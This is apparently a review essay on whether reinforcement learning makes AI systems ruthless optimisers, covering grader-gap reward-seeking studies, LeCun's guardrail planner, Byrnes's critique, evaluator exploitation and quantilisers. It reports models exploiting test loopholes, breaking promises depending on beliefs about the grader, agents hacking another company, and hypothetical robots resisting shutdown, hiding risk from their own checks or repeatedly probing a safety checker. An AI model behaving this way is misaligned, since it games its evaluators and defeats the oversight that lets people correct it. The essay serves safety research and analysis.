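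The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model already does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had to decide when to switch from a familiar tool to another. Before reinforcement learning, they split their choices between staying and switching in roughly the proportions found in their training text. Afterwards they chose more decisively and usually better, closing between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. When switching rarely succeeded during training, however, reinforcement learning strengthened the old habit and produced worse results than no further training. This suggests that optimisation can move a model away from imitation quite quickly, but only towards behaviour that the model already tries often enough.

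When asked what would change the forecast, Byrnes named some results that would be at least confusing. One was a model that still wasn't ruthless after enough reinforcement learning to make its chain of thought unrecognisable in any language. Another was a model producing results that its pretrained version would have about a 1 in 10^100 chance of reaching, even with the cleverest sampling, which would mean that later training had supplied more than 300 bits. Nobody has published such a measurement for the 2026 proofs, and it would be hard to make because no one can draw enough samples to estimate so small a chance directly.

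The models' mathematical proofs are a problem for Byrnes's argument whichever way such a measurement came out. If the proofs came mostly from imitation, then imitation can achieve much more than the argument allows, and the need for ruthless search becomes less certain. If they came mostly from reinforcement learning, then Byrnes was wrong about the source of the models' abilities. That result would still support the warning, because developers would already be adding the optimisation Byrnes fears, although the models have not obviously become completely ruthless so far.

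None of this settles the case of the sealed box. People chose the problems and had developed most of the surrounding mathematics, and Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematical answers are also quick to check, whereas scientific ideas can take centuries to check, as *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out. Ancient critics rejected the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun because the stars would then appear to shift over the year, but astronomers first measured that shift in 1838. A system that learned only from checked results might make slow progress on such questions. The proofs are good evidence that language models can go beyond what people have discovered, but weaker evidence that they could build a whole science on their own.

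### A harmless predictor in a loop

Even if a model only imitates people, it may be used to build a system that does more than imitate. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, describes a hypothetical text predictor that is very capable but has no goals, no memory and no more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought per answer. When its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model names some online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

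The model writes the program to call a language model because that is an obvious way to do the task, not because it has a hidden plan. If the user runs it, some copies of the program might start to record their results, recover from errors and coordinate with each other. The versions that work best shut down the rest. Soon a large system is pursuing paperclips, though the model's weights haven't changed and training never selected for such a system.

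The essay argues that very good answers to a broad question can include dangerous ones, whether or not the system giving them wants anything. The tiger in its title stands for this danger, and an agent is just the easiest way for it to do harm. The essay suggests that the danger would remain if people refused to run agents and only took a model's advice. For example, a model that helped them design an extremely productive factory might leave them with a machine that anyone could misuse.

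The story has weak points, some of which the essay acknowledges. The code might crash, or order far too many paperclips. The careful user in the story reads the code and doesn't run it, which is easy when nothing is trying to persuade them. The essay also gives its predictor better intuition than anyone who has ever lived, so it assumes much of the ability that makes the system dangerous. If Millidge is right, an ordinary predictor would probably keep recommending shops, because that is what people write. And there are far fewer ways for things to go wrong if the loop can't run arbitrary code or reach the internet.

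The mechanism is realistic, though. One of Millidge's readers expected people to build direct optimisers on top of amortised models, like AutoGPT, a program that ran a language model in a loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a contained example, since its agents improved a great deal while the language model inside them stayed the same. The essay therefore gives a good reason to judge the safety of the whole loop, not only the model inside it.

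### Tools, agents and bounded services

If the loop is the problem, developers could keep AI as a tool that answers questions and leaves the decisions to people. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will push them to build agents instead, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person. If a trading program can act in a thousandth of a second, a rival that needs human approval will miss most of its chances to trade. Gwern also argued that agents become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem, while a tool is limited to what its designers give it.

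In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether general ability requires a general agent. He described a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources and then stops. One service might design a circuit and another might test it. Some would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything, including AI research, without any one system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. People would still use powerful optimisers inside the services. A service might search a billion circuit designs, for example, but its task would not require it to keep running after the search.

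Both arguments are persuasive, and Gwern and Drexler disagree mainly about how much is lost by keeping the boundaries. Gwern's argument is strongest where speed matters or a task depends on many small decisions, and Drexler's is strongest where people can specify a piece of work and check it before using it. AgentDiscover combines the two. Its coding agent benefits from choosing its own search strategy, as Gwern would expect, but can't alter the evaluator, which is the kind of boundary Drexler wants. One risk in Drexler's design, identified in the tiger essay, is that somebody may connect bounded services into a loop that has no limits of its own.

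### Learning to please the grader

Byrnes's earlier essay describes how training might undo imitation. Suppose that 60% of a pretrained model's behaviour is dependably nice, 2% is nice only until there is a chance to cheat, and 38% is rude or incoherent (these figures are invented). Training on human approval removes the 38% but doesn't distinguish between the other two kinds, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1. Training on whether a task succeeds could change that ratio, because cheating sometimes succeeds. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

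Millidge had argued that amortised agents repeat and generalise whatever earned reward in the past, rather than aiming at reward. A model might instead learn to work out what its grader (the person or program that scores it) rewards, and then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

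Their main experiment, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on realistic but made-up documents such as news articles and textbooks. For the first copy, the documents implied that graders reward one style of code and that the developer prefers another. For the second, they implied the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers − how often the second copy uses that same style.

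If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both the grader and the developer has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap. The test needs the grader and developer to prefer different styles. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, explains that a model told only about the grader might adopt the grader's preferred style because it inferred that users wanted it too.

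The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. Its beliefs about the grader heavily affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early version.

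This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can replace imitation with something closer to optimisation. The researchers also checked the method on models with known habits. When they trained an open model to exploit its tests, its grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86. But the o3 evidence comes from one run of an older model, and the versions tested hadn't been through the safety training that precedes a release.

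*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why reward-seeking might spread, and predicts that more varied training makes this spread more likely. A simpler example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a developer can run 20 rounds of training in total, and each round doubles the weight of whatever reasoning earned the reward. Each kind of task has its own useful habit of reasoning, which starts with a weight of 100. Reward-seeking starts at 1 but works on every kind of task.

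| Kinds of task | Rounds for each habit | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | about 105 million | about 1 million |
| 2 | 10 | 102,400 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 2 | 400 | about 1 million |

With one kind of task, the habit keeps its lead over reward-seeking. With two or more, reward-seeking overtakes it, because every round strengthens reward-seeking while only some rounds strengthen any given habit. But if reward-seeking began a thousand times rarer, it would lose with two kinds of task and still win with ten. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly describes how traits that are common before reinforcement learning have an advantage during it. That supports the hope that a good character can last once established.

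In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues turned such arguments into a general mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Like the earlier arguments, the framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, developers who vary training to make their models more general also favour reward-seeking.

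### How far does the damage spread?

A model that tries to please its grader may keep its human-like aims elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do the things it had refused by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports models that learned to cheat at coding without becoming seriously misaligned in general.

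So training can produce a network that imitates decent human behaviour in some situations and ruthlessly pursues a high score in others. That is better than the complete ruthlessness Byrnes predicts, at least for current models, but the advantage would largely disappear if a model came to treat everything it does as a graded task.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty in realistic conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, these conversations made up a small share of the training, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health questions alone also reduced deception and cheating in other areas, and the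 model became harder to manipulate. These results favour the commenters who expected continued character training to work. They are less reassuring because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeking model could also score well on such tests. Measuring the grader gap before and after this training would help show whether the model had become more honest or only better at recognising what the tests reward.

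Reward-seeking matters for catastrophic risk because it makes a model's good behaviour depend on who is grading it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers how such motives might lead to people losing control, and acknowledges that its analysis is speculative. Reward-seeking also makes hybrids riskier. An ordinary imitator might find a flaw in an evaluator by chance once in 10,000 answers, so a program that samples ten answers will rarely find it. If a reward-seeking model looks for the flaw and finds it once in ten answers, the same program has a 65% chance of finding at least one exploit, and the evaluator will probably score that answer highest.

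### Learning without human data

Some researchers want to do without imitation. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by reinforcement from their own experience instead of from human data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has started Oak Lab with Khurram Javed for a similar purpose. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models cover roughly a quarter of what intelligence involves, and he and Javed argue that the world is too complex for any agent to stop learning.

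AlphaZero needed no human games, which shows why training without human data is attractive. Its lack of human values did no harm, because it could only move pieces on a board. A system that learned about the wider world in the same way would have no human character for later training to preserve, so its designers would have to put everything they cared about into its rewards or its limits. Byrnes has said it would definitely be confusing if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from checked results, and ended up with a system that wasn't ruthless. A company could test the argument fairly safely by doing this while its systems were still weak.

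## Does a hand-written objective with guardrails make a planner safe?

Yann LeCun wants programmers to write what people care about directly into a planner's objective, while training supplies its knowledge. He sketched this architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The objective would include guardrails, which make harmful plans score badly. LeCun thinks such a system would be easier to control than a language model. Critics reply that nobody yet knows how to write the guardrails.

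### LeCun's architecture

| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Training |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions | Training |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is | Programmers write it, and training can't change it |
| Critic | Predicts the intrinsic cost of later states | Training |
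| Actor | Searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost | A search algorithm, plus learned habits |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other parts to suit the task and sets subgoals | Training, by a method LeCun leaves open |

A short-term memory also stores past states and their costs. A state, s, is a list of numbers that the perception module works out from the sensors. Its total cost is

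C(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + … + v₁ × TC₁(s) + v₂ × TC₂(s) + …

Each IC is a fixed term of the intrinsic cost, each TC is part of the trainable critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. A lower cost is better, so a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. LeCun suggests fixed terms for damage to the robot, a low battery, curiosity and the pain of people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour.

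LeCun makes these terms untrainable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift in a bad direction. The configurator weakens this protection because it can set a term's weight close to zero, which leaves the term with almost no effect. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the weights could make the agent's drives, including its guardrails, hard to control, and calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal.

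### One decision

Suppose a household robot has to put a kitchen knife in a drawer while a child plays on the floor. Its programmers score each plan by the seconds it takes plus 10,000 times the predicted chance of hitting somebody. With these invented figures, LeCun's design would make the decision as follows:

1. The perception module estimates where the knife, the drawer and the child are.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, such as going straight past the child.
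3. The world model predicts the state after each movement.
4. The cost module adds up the costs. The direct route takes 8 seconds and has a 1% chance of a collision, so it scores 108.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the cost, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. A route round the table takes 14 seconds, has a 0.01% chance of a collision and scores 15.
6. Once the search settles on a sequence, the robot carries out its first movement or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

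The actor can improve a plan efficiently because it can calculate how a small change in any movement would change the total cost. Where that works badly, it can use tree search instead. Engineers have long controlled machines this way and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's design differs in that the world model and part of the cost are learned.

The child might stay still or run across the room, so the world model has to predict several futures. The planner can then minimise the average cost, or penalise plans whose outcomes vary a lot. It could also minimise the worst-case cost, which would probably make the robot wait until the child had gone.

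Planning takes a lot of computation, so LeCun also has the actor train a policy that copies the planner's choices and can handle familiar tasks without a search.

### The case that this is safe

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divided the objective into a task objective and a set of unchangeable guardrail objectives. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, not only the last one. This matters because a robot could swing a knife past a child's face and still end with the knife safely in the drawer. If the system plans at several levels, as a traveller might choose an airport before choosing how to get there, each level has its own guardrails.

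The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun's examples of guardrails include submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

The argument for safety is that engineers can read the objective, test each guardrail and correct it without retraining the whole system. A guardrail affects the score of every plan the actor considers, whatever the user has asked for. Because the planner works out its actions before taking them, a person or another program can also inspect the plan and reject it. LeCun calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning a language model makes harmful answers less common but doesn't produce a separate rule that people can read.

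The lecture also included an argument against language models. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. This assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models do recover, and the long proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible otherwise. This flaw doesn't affect the argument about readable guardrails, which doesn't depend on this one.

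In the lecture, guardrails are costs, so a large enough benefit can outweigh them. If a shortcut saves the robot 5 seconds and adds 0.04% to the chance of a collision, the risk adds only 4 to the plan's cost, so the robot takes the shortcut. Programmers could instead use a constraint that rejects any plan above a certain risk. They couldn't set the limit at zero, because moving near people always carries some risk. With a limit of 0.01% per movement, a robot that made 1,000 movements a day right at the limit would hit somebody about once every ten days. Even a formally verified constraint would limit only the predicted risk, which may be wrong.

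Training can't change the guardrails, but someone with a complete copy of the code could do so by editing the objective, as with the drug-design system.

### AMI Labs and the *Fortune* interview

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). According to Observer, it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a $3.5 billion valuation, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alex LeBrun as chief executive. Observer also reports that LeCun said in June the company would not achieve its larger ambitions within a year.

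AMI Labs describes its aim as systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". It doesn't explain there how the guardrails will work. Its intended uses include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. Process control probably suits hand-written objectives best, because instruments measure most of what matters. For example, a limit on tank pressure can refer directly to a gauge. An objective for patient care is harder to write, because no gauge measures whether the patient is better off.

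LeCun remains unworried about catastrophe. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published on 1 October 2026, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents totally preventable and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that were supposed to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), he worries more that large companies will shape regulation to keep out smaller competitors.

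Better sandboxes might well have prevented the hack, but the explanation also raises a difficulty for LeCun's own design. If agents can break into another company's systems while doing exactly what people asked, then people don't always know how to ask for what they want, and they could make the same mistake when writing an objective by hand. If engineers at one of the most experienced companies in the field could overlook ways out of the sandboxes they built, the programmers of a household robot could overlook ways around a rule about harm.

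### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who expects planners to be ruthless by default, answered LeCun's paper in detail in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He agreed that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody first works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost.

Some of the drives LeCun suggested would work against human control. A robot penalised for a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. One penalised for damage has a reason to avoid people who might damage it, and a curious one has a reason to escape people who keep it on dull work. These are the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Programmers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks a capable system may need curiosity to learn at all. Useful aims, such as designing a better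 solar cell, create similar incentives.

People have these drives too, but most also have social instincts that Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to program. Byrnes adds that someone without these instincts may be kind only while it benefits them, however well others treat them. So the design needs a cost term that produces real kindness, but LeCun's paper describes one only in a few phrases about company, praise, joy and pain.

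Byrnes had to guess how programmers might turn those phrases into code. They could pay people to watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether the people nearby are joyful and whether anyone is praising the robot. They would combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it, train a network to predict that score, and freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost. A robot could then get nearly perfect marks by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes expects some failure of this kind, though not necessarily this one.

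The robot might also find that videos of happy people score well, start making its own, and discover that a strange visual texture scores higher than any real person. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of exploitation of a learned evaluator, and here the evaluator is part of the supposedly fixed objective. Freezing the network stops training from making it worse, but also from correcting its mistakes.

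The critic can mispredict the intrinsic cost even if the intrinsic cost is perfect. The planner predicts only a limited distance ahead and relies on the critic's estimate beyond that. The system trains the critic on stored states, reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. LeCun allows the stored states to include ones that the world model only predicted, so errors in the world model can spread to the critic. As Byrnes points out, a planner that can invent new technology will also consider situations unlike any stored state, where its search is likely to find the critic's mistakes.

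Position papers leave many details open, and LeCun's leaves out nearly all of them, but Byrnes argues that whether the AI would care about people is too important to leave open. If biologists planned to create a new intelligent species and wrote only a few sentences about whether it would care about people, the sensible response would be to stop the project until they had an answer.

LeCun's later statements answer part of the criticism. His 2024 lecture separates guardrails from the task, and simple rules about arms and knives are much easier to program than empathy. But he still lists empathy and submission to humans among the guardrails, and neither the lecture nor AMI Labs' statement explains how a cost term would measure them.

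### Pointing at a concept in a learned model

Programmers can write a cost term for a low battery using the charge reading from a sensor. A term for an injured child is harder to write because they have to find the injury in the list of numbers that represents the world. Those numbers got their meanings in training, not from the programmers, so no entry is labelled "injury". The information may lie in a pattern across thousands of entries, mixed with information about other things.

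The pattern can also change as the perception module learns. Suppose that one entry tracks the distance to the nearest person, and programmers write a cost that rises as this number falls. After learning from another year of video, the perception module spreads the same information over forty entries. The cost term no longer measures distance, even though its code hasn't changed. Engineers can stop the perception module from learning, which gives up one of the main attractions of the design, or they can refit the cost term after every update. If they refit it, the objective is only as fixed as the refitting procedure. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* raised both problems, saying that people are hard to pick out in a world model and that the model itself is potentially a shifting mess.

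*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay about the same problem, observes that people value highly abstract things, while the easiest objectives to write are simple functions of sensor data. For example, a microphone can easily detect whether a child is crying. A child who isn't crying is usually unhurt, but a robot can also keep the microphone from picking up the crying by closing a door. The people who watched the SmartVault's predicted videos had the same problem, because a video could look good even if the diamond wasn't safe.

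The essay is hopeful because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts summarise the world so efficiently that very different minds will learn them. If "person" and "injury" are among them, a good world model should contain them in a form that engineers can find. The essay also describes evidence that models at the time represented the world less neatly. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked about the tower, the model answered as though it stood in Rome, but when they asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. The essay's explanation is that either the models were too weak to need a unified picture of the world, or researchers hadn't yet found it.

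If a world model represents injuries in several places, a guardrail connected to only one of them will miss some injuries. Even if designers found the right concept, they would still have to decide which cases it covers. Removing a splinter hurts a child, for instance, but most parents would want a robot to be able to do it.

### Keeping the modules separate

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, which argued that explicit planning is easier to interpret than a policy network, takes a position between LeCun's and Byrnes's. It proposes checking each plan for catastrophic states before the system acts. A powerful enough agent might learn to predict and avoid the checks, but the post argues that the visible structure gives the people checking a big advantage.

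This advantage depends on how engineers train the parts. In LeCun's design, information about how to reduce the cost can flow back through the world model to the actor, which needs it to improve its plans. This is harmless as long as the world model stays the same while the actor plans. But if engineers also let the cost train the world model, they reward it for predicting low-cost outcomes. A world model that failed to predict the child's presence would lower the cost of every route through the kitchen. Training the world model only on the accuracy of its predictions avoids that incentive. LeCun's paper mostly describes training of this kind, though it also mentions using the cost for learning.

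If the world model and the critic are trained separately, engineers can compare the world model's predictions with recordings and test the critic on states whose later costs they know. They can do this even if both are too complicated to interpret, because they know where each is stored and what it is supposed to do.

The learned habits are a gap in LeCun's design. LeCun explains that when the robot acts from its trained policy, it chooses the action without using the world model or the cost. So there is no predicted plan to inspect and no guardrail to lower its score. If the robot has put the knife away a thousand times in an empty kitchen, it may follow the same route when a child is sitting there. Engineers could have the world model check habitual actions as well, but that would lose some of the speed that made habits useful. If Beren Millidge is right that advanced hybrids will be mostly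 amortised, most of their actions would need this check.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* also expects many dangerous behaviours to arise from interactions between the parts, as in self-driving cars, where engineers understand each component but still need enormous amounts of testing. Safety would then depend a good deal on deployers' choices, such as how much power they give the system, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they check its plans. The post cites a computing rule of thumb that each extra nine of reliability, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, costs ten times as much, so a careless company could save a lot of money by settling for lower reliability.

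### Retargeting the search

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different use for a model's own concepts. Suppose training has produced a network containing a general search that can pursue many different targets. Researchers would find the part of the network that holds the current target, and the network's concept of what people want or of following instructions as intended. They would then make that concept the target. They wouldn't need to define human values in code, because the network would already have learned the concept.

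This requires finding both the search and the concept it should target. In a hybrid with a programmed search, the programmers already know where the search is and where its target goes, so they only have to find the concept. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* goes further and suggests keeping only the world model from a trained system, once people understand it, and writing a new search by hand to run on it. The result would be close to LeCun's architecture, but its objective would refer to concepts that researchers have located and tested.

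The Sokoban experiments are a small step in this direction. Researchers wrote routes into a network's plans and the agent usually followed them, but this changed its route on a grid, not the network's aim. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose model contains a concept of human welfare precise enough to serve as a planner's target. People use such a concept mainly to judge ordinary situations, whereas a planner would use it to rank every situation it could bring about, including bizarre ones. A small error in the concept could determine which one ranks highest.

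### A household robot told not to harm people

The robot with the knife shows what a readable objective can and can't do. Suppose that its guardrail counts only the predicted chance that the robot, or something it is holding, will hit a person. Suppose also that the world model tends to lose track of people the camera can't see. The actor now considers four plans:

| Plan | Seconds | Predicted chance of hitting someone | Score |
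| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight past the child | 8 | 1% | 108 |
| Go round the table | 14 | 0.01% | 15 |
| Go straight past with the camera facing the worktop | 9 | 0% | 9 |
| Shut the child out of the kitchen, then go straight to the drawer | 12 | 0% | 12 |

Without the guardrail, the robot would go straight past the child, because that route is quickest. The guardrail prevents this, even if the user tells the robot to hurry. If the programmers had typed 10 instead of 10,000, the robot would have chosen the direct route, which would have scored 8.1. Anyone reading the code could have found the mistake before the robot moved.

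But the robot chooses the plan with the camera turned away, whose real chance of a collision is still 1%. The plan scores well because the world model predicts an empty floor, not because the robot set out to deceive anyone. An engineer who reads the record of the search will see a route through the middle of the kitchen with no predicted risk, and may wonder why. The engineer can then make the cost treat any space out of view as possibly occupied, which raises this plan's score to 109. The correction takes a few lines of code and applies to every later plan.

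Next, the robot shuts the child out of the kitchen. That avoids a collision, but the child may now be alone at the top of the stairs, and the guardrail doesn't cover falls. The programmers could replace it with a cost for any injury in the house, but then the robot would gain by confining the child all day. If a playpen cut the chance of an injury from 0.1% to 0.01% an hour, using it would lower the expected cost by 9 every hour. The robot would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it prevents more injuries when it is on. Broadening the definition of harm to close gaps in the guardrail therefore gives the robot a reason to take control of the household.

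Some harm comes too late for the planner to predict. Suppose the planner predicts only one minute ahead, and the robot empties a bottle of drain cleaner into a cup so that it can rinse the bottle. Nobody drinks from the cup within that minute, so the guardrail adds no penalty. Only the critic could penalise the plan, and it was trained on a memory that contains nothing similar. A person checking the plan would probably notice the danger, but nobody will check a thousand plans a day.

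Engineers can deal with most of these failures one at a time in a kitchen, because the robot is slow, its reach is limited, and its owners can unplug it. The engineers would learn about many of the gaps in the rules from near misses. This works less well for a more capable planner with a wider range of actions, because it can find more ways around each rule, and the first one it uses may do irreversible damage.

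## Can a planner be limited so that it does not exploit its evaluator?

Each correction to the household robot's evaluator left another gap for its planner to find. Engineers could instead accept an imperfect evaluator and limit the planner, so that it searches less or chooses a plan that scores below the maximum. Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that nobody should build a system to maximise an evaluator's score in the first place.

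### Turner's argument about graders

Turner describes a system with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high grade, a plan that fools the grader works as well as one that makes diamonds, and may score much higher. The actor can fool the grader without tampering with any device, because the grader may be a function that the system applies to plans it is still considering. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

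Turner compares this to a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, and at first he would behave the same either way. But a boy who cares about her ratings may notice that they rise when he spends time near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. If he became clever enough, he might find a pattern of scribbles that raised her rating from 8 or 9 to 10 million, which a boy who cares about hard work would have no reason to look for.

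Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun still wants to have fun, and would reject a plan that only sounded fun. Turner also accepts that maximising is safe if the grader gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else, but the designers must then already know the plan.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault problem, replied that avoiding search for high-scoring plans would be fine if planning turned out not to be useful, or if someone could persuade everyone to give it up. Otherwise, he argued, people still need a way to get the benefits of planning safely. Turner had no proposal for that, and agreed that an agent with bad values of its own would be deadly too. Steven Byrnes thought the conflict remained but was harder to see. If an AI's concept of a diamond differs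 from its designers', it may produce things they regard as fakes but that it regards as diamonds made in a clever way.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, pointed out that people have values of their own and still think themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come across dangerous ideas just as often. Turner replied that in most such cases other people are deliberately spreading the ideas, and that a reflective agent would avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it.

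Readers of the forum post *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* had a similar argument about an agent built like AlphaZero, but with a learned world model. One expected the agent's tree search to look for states that the value network overrates. Another replied that a sensible agent would use its planner more carefully, just as a person wouldn't pay someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible. The first then explained how training might preserve a habit of looking for tricks. When the agent exploits an error, people label the result bad and training corrects the value network, but nothing penalises the part of the agent that suggested the trick. That part earns reward again when it finds the next error. The reply was that training would strengthen honest methods more because they would earn reward more steadily.

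This defence is plausible for some learned agents, but it doesn't work for a hand-written planner. The planner's code passes every candidate to the evaluator and has no step that checks whether the search is wise. A learned model could decide when to run the planner, as the coding agent in AgentDiscover does, but it would have to recognise when the evaluator had overrated a candidate.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests a more practical precaution, which is to keep safety checks out of the planner's score. A helper model, such as a safety checker, is more likely to fail if the main system is optimised against its output than if the main system pursues a largely independent goal. Even then, repeated attempts can defeat a check. If it misses 1% of bad plans, and the planner submits another bad plan after each rejection, the chance that one gets through within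 100 attempts is 63%. The program should therefore stop after a few rejections and call an engineer.

### Do softer choices help?

Some commenters blamed the rule of always choosing the highest-scoring plan. A common alternative, softmax, picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(U/T), where U is the plan's score and T controls how random the choice is. Wei Dai doubted that this would change much when the scores differ widely. If T is 1 and staying switched on scores 10 points more than shutting down, the agent will stay on about 22,000 times as often as it shuts down.

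Others suggested starting with a model of plausible plans and favouring those with higher scores. One commenter worked out that this amounts to maximising the average score minus a cost for departing from the model. The probability of choosing plan x is then proportional to

P(x) × exp(U(x)/T),

where P(x) is the model's probability for that plan. Suppose ordinary plans score 5, T is 1, and the model gives a plan that fools the evaluator a probability of one in a million. If that plan scores 15, the system will choose it about 2% of the time. If it scores 30, the system will choose it more than 99.99% of the time. The softer rule therefore protects against moderate errors, but not against the extreme ones that heavy-tailed evaluators make.

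### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a rule whose guarantee doesn't depend on how large the evaluator's errors are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of a program told to win money on the stock market, whose objective omits the danger of causing a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans that careful people would make. It ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, with the plans that people make more often still more likely to be chosen.

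The central property of a quantiliser is that it chooses any plan a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the plan's probability under the trusted distribution (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring plan they might ever make.

Suppose q is 0.01 and one in a million of the trusted plans would cause a disaster. At worst, all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%, where they make up one plan in 10,000. The quantiliser's risk of picking one can't exceed that, however badly the evaluator overrates them. Picking the best of 100 samples has the same limit on risk but a lower average score. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 100 scores 2.51 on average, compared with 2.67 for the quantiliser's choice.

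The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. If the trusted plans do an average of k units of harm that the score leaves out, the quantiliser does at most k/q on average. Carey shows that this bound depends on the missing effects never being beneficial. Otherwise, the top-scoring 1% of plans could each do 99 units of harm while the other 99% each did 1 unit of good. The trusted plans' average harm would then be zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do 99 units of harm every time.

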